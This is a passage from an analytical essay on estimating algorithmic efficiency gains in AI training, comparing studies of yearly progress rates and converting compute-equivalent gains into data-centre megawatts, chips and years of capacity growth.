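The choice of reference method matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that use the same algorithms every year and differ only in how much compute is used to train them. These models are always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, but their efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by 63% a year. Using the LSTM as the reference would therefore suggest rapid algorithmic progress even though the algorithms hadn't changed.

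That example assumes that the mixture-of-experts gain is constant, which is doubtful. A reader commenting on *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a LessWrong forum post about the study, argued that most comparisons give these models too little text, and that the true gain is 3 for models that use an eighth of their network at a time and 6 for models that use 1/32. Forethought cites two other studies in which the gain rises with compute. One found a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOP, and the other found a gain of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. These estimates are far apart, but if either study is right, scale accounts for even more of past progress than Gundlach and colleagues found.

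Gains can also shrink as training runs get larger. Forethought cites a study of data filtering in which removing low-quality text helped small runs, helped larger ones less, and made results worse when runs used enough compute.

### An earlier test with nanoGPT

Six months before Gundlach's paper, a University of Chicago team asked the same question to judge export controls on chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorts advances into two classes. Compute-independent advances give a similar benefit at low and high compute. Compute-dependent advances give a large benefit at high compute but little benefit, or even harm, at low compute.

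The team ran the experiments with nanoGPT, the small training program that the speedrun is named after. Josephson (2025), a member of the team, describes the main model in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* as a version of GPT-2 cut down from 1.5 billion parameters to about 165 million. Three changes that the team classed as compute-independent (layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention) gave a combined gain of about 3.5. With the changes classed as compute-dependent, the smaller of two models did worse than the baseline and the larger did about as well. One of these changes was multi-query attention, which saves memory and so is useful mainly when a model is too large for its chips.

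Gundlach and colleagues point out that FlashAttention saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations, so any part of the 3.5 that came from it is a gain in speed, not compute. The compute-dependent changes never became clearly better than the baseline. The claim that they would at a larger scale is an inference from the trend and from their use by developers of large models.

Sanderson and colleagues did not run their own training experiments on the most important inventions. For the Transformer, they used the translation results in the 2017 paper that introduced it. The small version matched the best earlier system with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP instead of 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a factor of 23, and the large version did so with 2.3 × 10¹⁹ instead of 1.2 × 10²¹, a factor of 52, so Sanderson and colleagues put the gain at 20 to 50 times. They class the Transformer as compute-dependent partly because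 an earlier study had found LSTMs more efficient at small scale. Gundlach's fitted curves for the two architectures do cross, but only at around 10¹³ FLOP, less than any practical language model uses.

Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of the field's cumulative gain to compute-dependent advances, but says the team classified the advances by combining its small-model results with published work rather than by testing them at several scales. The nanoGPT runs are better evidence for the other half of the conclusion, that some useful improvements work at any scale and would continue if hardware were limited.

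### Extrapolating over five orders of magnitude

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) finds Gundlach's explanation plausible, but objects to how far it extrapolates from the data. The experiments used between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷, while the headline gain is for 10²³ FLOP, five orders of magnitude above the largest Transformer run and more than six above the largest LSTM run. The largest commercial training runs use a thousand times more compute than 10²³ FLOP.

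Extrapolating this far magnifies the effect of any error in the exponents. The table below starts from the revised gain of 29 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP and keeps the Transformer's exponent at 0.093.

| LSTM's exponent | Rise in gain per tenfold compute | Gain at 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.064 | 2.8 | 26,000 |
| 0.067 | 2.4 | 9,900 |
| 0.070 | 2.1 | 4,000 |

Changing one exponent by less than 5% changes the estimate by a factor of about 2.5 in either direction. The sensitivity analysis in the revised version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper gives totals from 485 to 35,860. The lines may also not stay straight. As Epoch AI notes, scale-dependence measured at small scale may itself change at a larger one. Kaplan's rule, for example, fit small runs well but went wrong when developers extended it.

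Gundlach and colleagues concede much of this. They found little published work on scaling LSTMs, and they accept that better settings could improve the LSTM's curve. As a precedent, they note that researchers long believed stochastic gradient descent was much worse than Adam (the rule from which AdamW derives) for training Transformers, until others found settings that nearly closed the gap. They defend the Transformer's curve by noting that its exponent is close to the range of 0.092 to 0.106 in an independent study that used the same tokens and similar text. Another well-known study, which used different tokens and text, found 0.154. Hans Gundlach told Epoch AI's writer that the runs were small because the project had little compute, but their size is still a limitation.

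The extrapolation can be compared with results at two levels of compute. At the compute of 2017, it gives the Transformer a gain of 91, or 77 after the revision, while the translation results suggest 20 to 50. The extrapolation is therefore 1.5 to 4.5 times too high, though translation is a different task and not all the systems that the Transformer beat were LSTMs. At the compute of 2023, the original total of 6,930 was about a third of Ho and colleagues' 22,000, and Gundlach and colleagues suggested that data, tokens and many small inventions could account for the rest. The revised total is smaller than the 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Rough agreement with the 22,000 would be weak support in any case, because that figure is very uncertain and matching the total would not show that the breakdown is right.

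So the evidence that the gain grows with scale is much stronger than the evidence for how large it becomes. The gain roughly quadrupled within the range that Gundlach and colleagues measured, but estimating whether it reaches 4,000 or 26,000 at 10²³ FLOP requires extrapolation and is close to a guess.

Epoch AI also objects that the study has no experiments on data and nothing on post-training. Gundlach and colleagues reply that reasoning models came after the period they studied, and they cite an estimate that the shift to such models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. On data, they rely on a comparison in which most common collections of web text were within a factor of 3 of each other in efficiency, although the team that made the comparison claimed a factor of 10 for its own collection. Epoch AI doubts that scale can explain everything, because models improved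 a great deal in 2025 without much growth in training compute, and it thinks better data is the more likely cause.

Gains from post-training methods may also depend on scale. A model trained by rewarding correct answers must solve some problems by itself before there is anything to reward, and a very small model may solve none. Forethought thinks these methods probably work better at larger scale, but finds no conclusive evidence and no agreed way to test this.

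Gundlach's later study, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds an efficiency gain of about 1.6 times a year when data and model size stay fixed, close to what the earlier experiments imply at a fixed size. This supports the claim that progress is slower without scaling, but it cannot show how much faster progress is with scaling.

New methods are therefore hard to judge early. In 2017, a laboratory with only 10¹⁵ FLOP to spend would have seen the Transformer as a sixfold improvement. A method that performs worse at small scale but improves faster with compute would look like a failure, and the laboratory might drop it. The opposite mistake seems to be common as well. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. The remedy is to test at three or four scales and compare the slopes, which takes more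 compute than a single small test but far less than a failed large run.

### Two calculations for one year's progress

An AI company comparing this year's model with last year's has a much easier task than Gundlach did, because the two runs differ in size by a small factor, but it still has to choose a scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, sets out two ways to do the calculation, using numbers invented for illustration.

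Suppose a company trained its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026, using better algorithms, with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It can ask how much compute the 2025 algorithms would need to match the 2026 model. Or it can use the 2026 algorithms to train a smaller model with only 10²⁵ FLOP, the 2025 budget, and ask how much compute the 2025 algorithms would need to match that model.

| What the 2025 algorithms must match | Compute of the 2026 algorithms | Compute the 2025 algorithms would need | Gain |
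|---|---|---|---|
| The 2026 model as built | 3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | About 3 |
| The 2026 algorithms at the 2025 budget | 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 |

Matching the model as built shows how much extra hardware the company would have needed this year without its new algorithms, which is the right figure for deciding whether the research was worth its cost. Matching at the 2025 budget shows how much the new algorithms would have helped if the company had bought no more chips. The second figure is the right one for forecasts of progress on fixed hardware, including those about an intelligence explosion.

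The calculations also require different amounts of extrapolation. To match the model as built, the company has to extend its 2025 curve from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the compute of its largest run with those algorithms. At the 2025 budget, it has to extend the curve only by a factor of 2.5. But it must either use another 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model it doesn't need or estimate that model's performance from smaller runs.

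In this example the choice makes a difference of a third, because compute grew only threefold between the two models. This difference is small next to the uncertainties in most published gains, but it can be large over a wider range of compute. In another of Davidson's invented examples, mixture-of-experts has a gain of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP. Someone who credits it with a factor of 4 is also counting the effect of a hundred-thousandfold increase in compute.

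Davidson guesses that when people in the industry cite tenfold annual gains, they mean the gain on the model as built, measured over a short interval. If so, scale-dependence inflates the figures only slightly. The methods are unpublished, so Davidson asks the companies to release the data that would settle the question.

A small yearly difference also compounds. If every year were like the invented one, five years of gains would multiply to about 410 when measured on the model as built, and to about 98 when measured at the previous year's budget. Even the 98 is not the gain the algorithms would have achieved on 2025 hardware, because the budget used for the comparison grows each year. To measure that gain, the company would have to train each new generation of algorithms at 10²⁵ FLOP.

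### What a published gain should state

A compute-equivalent gain can be converted into hardware only if whoever publishes it gives four details:

- the reference method, including how carefully the researchers tuned it, since the same model can show growth of 63% a year against one reference and none against another
- the scale, as an amount of compute, and whether that is the old method's budget or the new one's
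- the target that both methods had to reach, such as a loss on a named body of text or a score on a benchmark
- whether the researchers measured the gain or extrapolated it, and from what range of compute

The claim that algorithms have become 20,000 times more efficient comes from comparing a one-layer LSTM with a modern mixture-of-experts Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at around 10²³ FLOP, the Transformer would need about 21,400 times less pretraining compute to reach the same loss on web text. They extrapolated this from LSTM runs below 10¹⁷ FLOP, took the mixture-of-experts factor from other people's work, and have since halved their corresponding estimate for 2023.

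## Estimating how fast AI algorithms improve each year

Companies publish few controlled comparisons of their old and new training methods, so outsiders mostly use records of released models to estimate how fast the whole field improves. For each model, they need to know how much compute its training took, how capable it is and when it came out.

A gain by a factor of G over t years averages G^(1/t) per year. For example, a hundredfold gain is 10 times a year if it took two years, and 3.2 times a year if it took four. Some studies give a halving time instead. If the compute needed for a result halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of 2^(12/8), or 2.8, each year.

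### Following the least compute that reaches a fixed score

The simpler method is to choose a level of capability, find the first model that reached it, and then find each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The yearly rate of improvement is given by the slope of a line through these models on a graph of the logarithm of compute against time.

Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet study for OpenAI is an early comparison of algorithmic and hardware gains. To match AlexNet's accuracy, successive record holders needed less training compute than AlexNet: 4.3 times less for GoogLeNet in 2014, 11 times less for MobileNet in 2017 and 44 times less for EfficientNet in 2019. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over the seven years from AlexNet to EfficientNet. The yearly improvement factors are about 1.7 for algorithms and 1.4 for hardware.

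Yearly rates estimated from short intervals are much less reliable. OpenAI also reports that it retrained its system for the video game Dota 2 with a fifth of the compute, three months after the original. That would be a 625-fold (5⁴) gain per year if the same saving were repeated every three months, which is very unlikely.

Two models can be enough for a rough estimate. Epoch AI compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Both took about the same compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b scores much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. To convert the higher score into an equivalent amount of compute, Epoch AI uses the relationship between MMLU scores and pretraining compute among OpenAI's other models that do not reason at length before answering. It estimates a gain of 2 to 5 times a year, or about 40 to 4,300 times over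 5.2 years.

This estimate has errors in both directions. OpenAI's models improved in method as well as in size, so the relationship counts some of the effect of better algorithms as an effect of compute, which makes the gain look too small. But gpt-oss-20b reasons before it answers and may have learned from a larger model's outputs, and its pretraining compute doesn't include the compute used for either, which makes the gain look too large.

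Scher (2025) applied the method to many models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a LessWrong forum post. He took compute estimates from Epoch AI's database and measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. Each index score gives its own line, and five of these lines are below.

| Score to reach | Record-setting models | Period | Fall in compute per year |
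|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 8.6 times |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 – July 2025 | 210 times |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 – September 2025 | 17 times |
| 45 | 6 | February – September 2025 | 30,000 times |
| 50 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 2.1 times |

The median of all the scores is 16 times a year. An average on a logarithmic scale, giving more weight to the scores Scher trusted more, is 57 times a year.

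The 30,000 comes partly from the choice of starting point. In Scher's data, the line for a score of 45 begins with Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. Scher left out OpenAI's earlier model o1, which would have come first, because he had no good estimate of its compute. About a week after Grok 3, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with an estimated tenth of the compute. Scher notes that algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week. When he excluded Grok 3 and another very large model, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 but the median stayed at 16, so the median is the safer figure.

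Errors in the compute estimates also tend to make progress look faster. The method selects the model that seems to have used the least compute, which may be a model whose compute estimate is too low. Early versions of Scher's analysis put progress at about 200× a year, until he corrected a few wrong entries in the database.

### Fitting capability, compute and time together

The other method uses all the models, including those that set no record. In its simplest form, the researcher fits

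S = k × ln C + b × t

where S is a capability score, C is training compute and t is the release date in years. The number k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures how much it rises each year at the same compute. An old method needs e^(b/k) times as much compute to make up for one year's progress, so e^(b/k) is the yearly gain.

Compute and time rise together. If each year's best model used five times the compute of the previous year's, capability would rise by k × ln 5 + b a year, and nobody could tell from the trend how much of the rise came from each term. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, on which the best models improve by 0.55 units a year. Assuming fivefold annual growth in compute, all three rows below fit that rise exactly.

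| Assumed k | Rise due to compute | Rise due to algorithms | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 20 |
| 0.168 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 5.3 |
| 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 3.1 |

To find k separately, *Rosetta Stone* uses families of models that a developer trained with the same methods and data but different amounts of compute. Three families were usable, all from Meta, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, and b was 0.297 among the most capable models, which gives e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times a year. LLaMA 2 alone gives 4 times a year, and LLaMA 3.1 alone gives 20. *Rosetta Stone* finds no explanation for why LLaMA 3.1 was so different and no strong reason to exclude it.

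Estimates from other methods varied. Fitting k to all models at once gave 2.7 or 3.5, depending on which models counted as the frontier. Fitting k and b together gave 20. Tracking the least compute needed to reach fixed levels of capability gave a median of about 10, with individual results from 2 to 400.

Epoch AI had earlier applied statistical fitting to about a hundred image classifiers. It found that better algorithms were worth a doubling of compute every nine months (95% interval 4 to 25 months), or 2.5 times a year. It also showed that the simpler method's result can change by a factor of about ten depending on whether the chosen target is easy or hard.

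*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to text. It used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known scores for predicting Wikipedia articles or newspaper text. Its formula lets effective model size and effective training data grow exponentially over time, each at its own rate. Training compute is roughly proportional to size times data, so the two rates add to give the growth rate of effective compute. For example, if algorithms double effective size every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, they double effective compute every 8 months.

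Ho and Besiroglu's team tested about 90 versions of the formula by checking how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gives a halving time of 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), equivalent to a gain of 2.7 times a year. The widely quoted "3 times a year" comes from this result, as does the range of 2 to 6 in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The study covers only pretraining.

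Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a measure of practical ability instead. The evaluation organisation METR rates models by their time horizon, the length of software task they complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months, growing about 3.3-fold a year. Within two families of models, it rose roughly as compute to the power 0.454. Effective compute must therefore have grown by 3.3^(1/0.454), or about 14-fold a year. If physical compute grew fourfold a year, algorithms account for the remaining factor of about 3.5. Whitfill and colleagues reach the same estimate from their data, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37.

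A newer study covers far more models but does not narrow the range much. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They divided the models into three periods and found that progress shared by all developers between the first period and the last was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. The midpoints of those periods are about 20 months apart, so the rate is about 3.5-fold a year. But according to their coefficients, the whole gain came between the first and second periods. Among the 122 models from major developers, the shared gain was only about 2.2-fold and was not statistically significant.

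### The estimates side by side

| Source | Evidence | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | – |
| Epoch AI, image recognition | About 100 image classifiers | 2.5 | 1.4–8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 (*Rosetta Stone*) | Combined benchmarks, three model families | 6 | 1–50 |
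| Whitfill and colleagues | METR time horizons, 2019–2025 | 3.5 | 2–37 |
| Scher | Ten-benchmark index, 2023–2025 | 16 (median) | 2–200, around his own estimate of 20 |
| Mertens and colleagues | 809 language models, 2022–2025 | About 3.5 | – |

Anson Ho, who led the 2024 and *Rosetta Stone* studies, reviewed most of this evidence in Epoch AI's essay. After updating the 2024 study's data, he gives its estimate a much wider interval, from 1.5 to 64. His own best guess is 10 times a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. He adds that this guess might change from one day to the next.

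Ho also gives a good reason to doubt the estimate of 10 times a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, came out almost six years apart, so that rate implies that DeepSeek's methods were nearly a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. Their designs do not look different enough for that. At 3 times a year, the factor would be about 650. The cost of matching GPT-2 fell about 600-fold in seven years, which is only 2.5 times a year even with cheaper hardware included. But GPT-2 is small by current standards and some gains grow with scale, so this figure may understate progress in larger models.

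Several estimates are close to 3 times a year, but they do not all measure the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists the 2024 result alongside a guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a figure of 3 from *The Price of Progress* (2025). *The Price of Progress* studies the price of running models. It found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, or about 3 after adjusting for cheaper hardware and including only openly available models. Tadepalli uses a version of this estimate from one science test, 3.22 times a year with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75. A model can become cheaper to run without becoming cheaper to train, so the price data give little support to a rate of 3 for training.

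### Why the estimates differ so much

Few models can be compared over long periods, because leading companies seldom disclose how much compute they use and benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. With only two or three models on a trend line, one unusual release can determine the slope. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

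The 2024 formula assumes that all laboratories have equally good algorithms at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this is false and can bias the result in either direction. If laboratories with better algorithms use less data, models trained on a lot of data will perform relatively poorly, so the fit will underestimate how much data helps and attribute too much of the progress to algorithms. It will attribute too little to algorithms if the best laboratories instead use the most data.

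Whitfill simulated both cases with the dates and dataset sizes of the real models. When the true rate of improvement in data efficiency was 45% a year, the fit gave 93% in the first case and 16.5% in the second. These results depend on his assumption about how much laboratories differ, but laboratories certainly do differ a lot. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as efficiently. Even among models from the same company, the most efficient tenth got at least 41 times as much from their compute as the least efficient tenth.

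Whitfill's most alarming figure, a roughly ninefold overstatement of progress in the 2024 study, is less certain. Controlled experiments put the exponent for training data at about 0.37, whereas the study's fit has about 0.04. Calculating the rate of progress involves dividing by this exponent, so Whitfill suggests the ninefold figure as a first pass. Applied to the whole growth rate, it would reduce growth from 2.7 times a year to 1.1. But the study mostly leaves out the irreducible loss, and that omission by itself makes a fitted exponent smaller. The omission would also shrink the term for yearly progress in the numerator, so much of the error could cancel. Ho and Besiroglu's team report that including the irreducible loss did not change their halving times in practice.

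**Benchmark targeting.** Developers can train for the tests they expect people to use, and newer models have had more opportunity to benefit. To check for this, *Rosetta Stone* compared nine recent benchmarks on which major developers had published scores with ten on which they had not. Models rated 0.12 units higher on the first group, which at a k of 0.168 is equivalent to doubling their compute. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few benchmarks the test could easily miss a real effect. Targeting inflates the estimated yearly rate only if it has increased over time, since a constant advantage would not change the rate.

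Most compute estimates cover only pretraining, while benchmark scores also reflect post-training, so comparing the two can overstate algorithmic progress. Suppose a new model matches a two-year-old one with a hundredth of the pretraining compute, which implies a gain of 10 times a year. If the new model's post-training used as much compute as its pretraining, the true gain is 50 times over the two years, or 7.1 times a year. Scher believes that post-training added less than 10% to the compute for most of his models, though far more for Grok 4. The 2024 study instead understates progress, because it measures only how well a model predicts text and so misses post-training gains. Anthropic has estimated those gains at another 3 times a year, but it called the figure informal and gave no reasoning for it.

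Reasoning models use more compute each time they answer. Scher compares them at their highest setting, so some of the training compute he counts as saved has only moved to inference.

### Catch-up and the frontier

Scher's 16 and the 2024 study's 2.7 also differ because they describe different kinds of progress. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. Frontier progress is how fast better algorithms would raise the best capability achievable with a given amount of compute.

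Catch-up is easier to observe, since the original model and the later models that match it with less compute all exist. Seven and a half months after Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, the company's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed falls by a factor of at least 40 a year, although the newer model costs more to use because it writes much longer answers.

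To measure algorithmic progress at the frontier, researchers need to estimate how well last year's methods would have performed with this year's compute. Usually nobody has trained a model that way, so they have to extrapolate from smaller ones.

Catch-up can be faster because followers know that the result is possible, may know how the leader did it, and can distil the leader's model. For example, Mertens and colleagues found that the least compute a major developer needed to reach a low MMLU-Pro score of 15% fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP. When they included small developers, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. The 10^21.4 figure is for Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down and distilling a larger model, and it excludes the compute used to train that larger model.

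The estimate also depends on which model is the starting point. A reader of Scher's post argued that catching up with Grok or the largest Llama, which used a lot of compute for their ability, should be counted separately from catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. The reader also thought Scher's figures were too high, but their forecasts were similar. A score of 65 on the index took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in September 2025. Scher expected that requirement to fall 20-fold in a year, and the reader expected about 13-fold. Both thought 3-fold a year was too low for catch-up.

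For rules that limit training compute, the relevant rate is catch-up, which is how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. It explains that regulators would have to keep lowering a threshold as dangerous models needed less compute to train, and that developers could eventually train them on small clusters nobody monitors. At 3 times a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in just over four years. The same drop would take two years at 10 times a year and about 13 months at 60 times.

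Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, reduces the compute needed only up to the stronger model's level. The compute needed to match existing models can therefore fall quickly without the best models improving equally fast on the same chips.

### Dividing past progress between algorithms and compute

Effective compute is a product, so the usual way to divide its growth is to compare logarithms. Eli, in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, another LessWrong post, estimates yearly growth of 6.3 times from software and 4.5 times from compute. The software share is then

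ln 6.3 ÷ (ln 6.3 + ln 4.5) = 55%

The algorithmic share of combined growth depends on which estimate of the yearly algorithmic gain one accepts. With compute growing fivefold a year, the share is 41% for a threefold gain and 59% for a tenfold gain. At the ends of Anson Ho's range, twofold and 50-fold, it is 30% and 71%.

The 2024 study estimates that from 2014 to 2023 algorithms contributed a factor of 22,000 and physical compute a factor of about a million, which makes compute's share 58% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The study also divides the improvement in text prediction using Shapley values, which average the difference each cause makes when the causes are added in every possible order. More compute accounted for 60–95% of the improvement and algorithms for 5–40%, depending on the models compared. Between a simple network from 2012 and an LSTM from 2016, better algorithmic efficiency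 accounts for 41% of the improvement. Between an early Transformer and GPT-3, it accounts for only 7%, because GPT-3 was so much larger. For image recognition, Epoch AI attributed about 45% of the improvement to algorithms, 45% to compute and 10% to more data.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. Their main comparison is between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, whose MMLU-Pro scores are 30% and 85%. They convert the scores to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, on which the difference is 2.5. Compute contributes +2.9, shared progress +0.7, the companies' own methods +0.3, and a leftover term for the individual models −1.3. (The parts do not quite add up because of rounding.)

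The compute figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is an outside estimate. If it is ten times too high, the contribution of compute falls from 2.9 to 2.1 and the leftover term rises from −1.3 to −0.5. The conclusion that compute dominates is more secure than these numbers, because it held when Mertens and colleagues removed all models whose data came from the same source.

The share of past progress credited to algorithms is whatever remains after researchers subtract the effect of compute. Cunningham and colleagues compare it to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. A residual can include gains that were possible only because compute was growing, so even if algorithms supplied half of past progress, progress would not necessarily continue at half speed when compute stopped growing.

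They illustrate this with two models, in which T is training compute and A is the quality of algorithms. In the conventional model, capability is A × T. In the other, which is deliberately extreme, better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them, so capability is A × T up to a maximum of T². If T is 1,000 and A is 100, capability is 100,000 in both models, and they give the same results for everything that has happened so far. If A then rises to 10,000 while T stays at 1,000, capability reaches 10 million in the conventional model but only 1 million in the other.

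Research also uses compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume that new algorithms come mainly from experiments, and that better ideas get harder to find. In their model, the yearly gain from algorithms shrinks towards zero if experimental compute stops growing, regardless of how much of past progress came from algorithms.

Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason to expect more from fixed hardware. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were planning ever larger training runs. With a fixed amount of compute, they would look for different algorithms, as university laboratories with small budgets already do. Nobody can settle this from the records of released models, because the compute used for the leading models grew throughout the period the records cover.

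## Turning a gain into chips, megawatts and years of construction

A compute-equivalent gain applies to one kind of work, but a data centre usually runs many. To convert a gain G into hardware, the owner also needs s, the share of the machines' time that the affected work took up before the change.

### From a share of the work to megawatts

Call the size of the fleet (all the machines an owner runs) 1. The unaffected work still needs 1 − s of the fleet, and the affected work, which used to need s, now needs s/G. The same work therefore fits on a fleet of size 1 − s + s/G. If the owner fills the freed machines with more of the same mix of work, the fleet is worth

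1 ÷ (1 − s + s/G)

times its actual size. Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law.

Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, Tennessee, is a convenient unit of data-centre capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates its IT power, the capacity needed to power its computing hardware, at 946 MW. That made it the largest AI data centre in operation in September, but by November New Carlisle, an Amazon site that Anthropic uses, had overtaken it with 1,037 MW.

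A threefold gain on all of Colossus 2's work would be equivalent to adding two more sites of the same size. If the gain affects only 30% of the work, the same work needs 1 − s + s/G = 0.8 times as much computing capacity. The site can then do 1.25 times as much work, which is equivalent to adding about 236 MW. The table gives the equivalent extra megawatts for other cases.

| Share of work affected | G = 2 | G = 3 | G = 10 | Work becomes free |
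|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 68 | 94 | 105 |
| 30% | 167 | 236 | 350 | 405 |
| 70% | 509 | 828 | 1,611 | 2,207 |
| 100% | 946 | 1,892 | 8,514 | No limit |

A gain on 30% of the work can be worth at most 405 MW, because the other 70% takes as long as before. Doubling a gain on a small share of the work is often worth less than a modest gain on a large share.

The formula's figure of 236 MW applies if the mix of work stays the same after the owner reuses the freed machines. A threefold gain on 30% of the work frees 189 MW. The gain is worth 189 MW if all of that capacity goes to the unaffected work, and 568 MW if it all goes to the affected work, where each machine now does three times as much.

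The 946 MW figure for Colossus 2 is an estimate. Epoch AI says about 80% of its IT power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the site's IT power could plausibly be anywhere from 676 to 1,324 MW. IT power also leaves out cooling. To get a facility's total power, Epoch AI usually multiplies IT power by 1.2 for large cloud companies and by 1.4 for others. The 1.4 multiplier would turn 236 MW of IT power into about 330 MW.

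Chips are often a better unit than megawatts. An H100-equivalent is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of which is 375,000. Based on the rated power in Epoch AI's chip sales data, the chips alone would draw about 476 MW to provide that quarter with A100s (the generation before the H100), 263 MW with H100s and 154 MW with Google's TPU v6e. An algorithm that saves a fixed number of operations therefore saves fewer megawatts as chips become more efficient.

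### AlphaEvolve and other savings across whole fleets

AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which language models write programs, and automatic tests select the ones to develop further. Google DeepMind reported in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that the system had found a better scheduling rule for Borg, the software that assigns jobs to Google's machines. The rule had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide compute. VentureBeat explains that the rule targets "stranded resources", such as processors that sit idle because their machine has no memory left for another job.

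The 0.7% already refers to the whole fleet, so it needs no adjustment for s. It is equivalent to about 7 MW for every gigawatt of machines, or 66 MW for a fleet of ten sites the size of Colossus 2. This is a gain in utilisation and would not show up in a count of FLOP, because no job needs fewer operations.

AlphaEvolve also sped up a matrix-multiplication kernel, a small program that carries out one kind of calculation on a chip, by 23%. This shortened the training run of Gemini, Google's main language model, by only 1%. Running 1.23 times as fast cuts the kernel's time by 19%, so by the fleet-share formula the kernel must have taken up about 5% of training time. Google DeepMind also reports a speed-up of up to 32.5% for another kernel, FlashAttention, but does not report the effect on a whole training run, so outsiders cannot convert that gain into hardware.

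Google has since deployed other scheduling methods on Borg. Google Research's *Solving virtual machine puzzles* describes one that predicts how much longer each virtual machine (a rented slice of a computer) will run. It places those likely to finish at about the same time on the same computer, so that whole computers become free. The predictions change as a virtual machine runs. One was expected to last 0.2 days when it started, but after it had run for a day, it was expected to run for another four.

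The hundreds of megawatts that Meta reported saving in 2026 are probably a larger share of its fleet's power than Google's 0.7%. For 200 MW to be only 0.7%, Meta's machines would have to draw about 29 GW. But Meta's figure is the total saving from many separate fixes, whereas Google's comes from one scheduling rule.

### From a gain to years of growth

A gain can also be compared with the time the industry takes to add the same capacity. If capacity grows by a factor of g each year, it grows by a factor of G in t years when g^t = G, so

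t = ln G ÷ ln g

The answer depends on which kind of capacity g describes. All the growth rates below are Epoch AI's estimates.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Period | Years of growth equal to a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | Since 2024 | 2.5 |
| Installed AI computing capacity | 3.3 times | Since 2022 | 1.9 |
| Installed AI computing capacity | 2.6 times | Latest year | 2.4 |
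| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6 times | Latest year | 1.5 |
| Compute of the largest language-model training runs | 5 times | Since 2020 | 1.4 |

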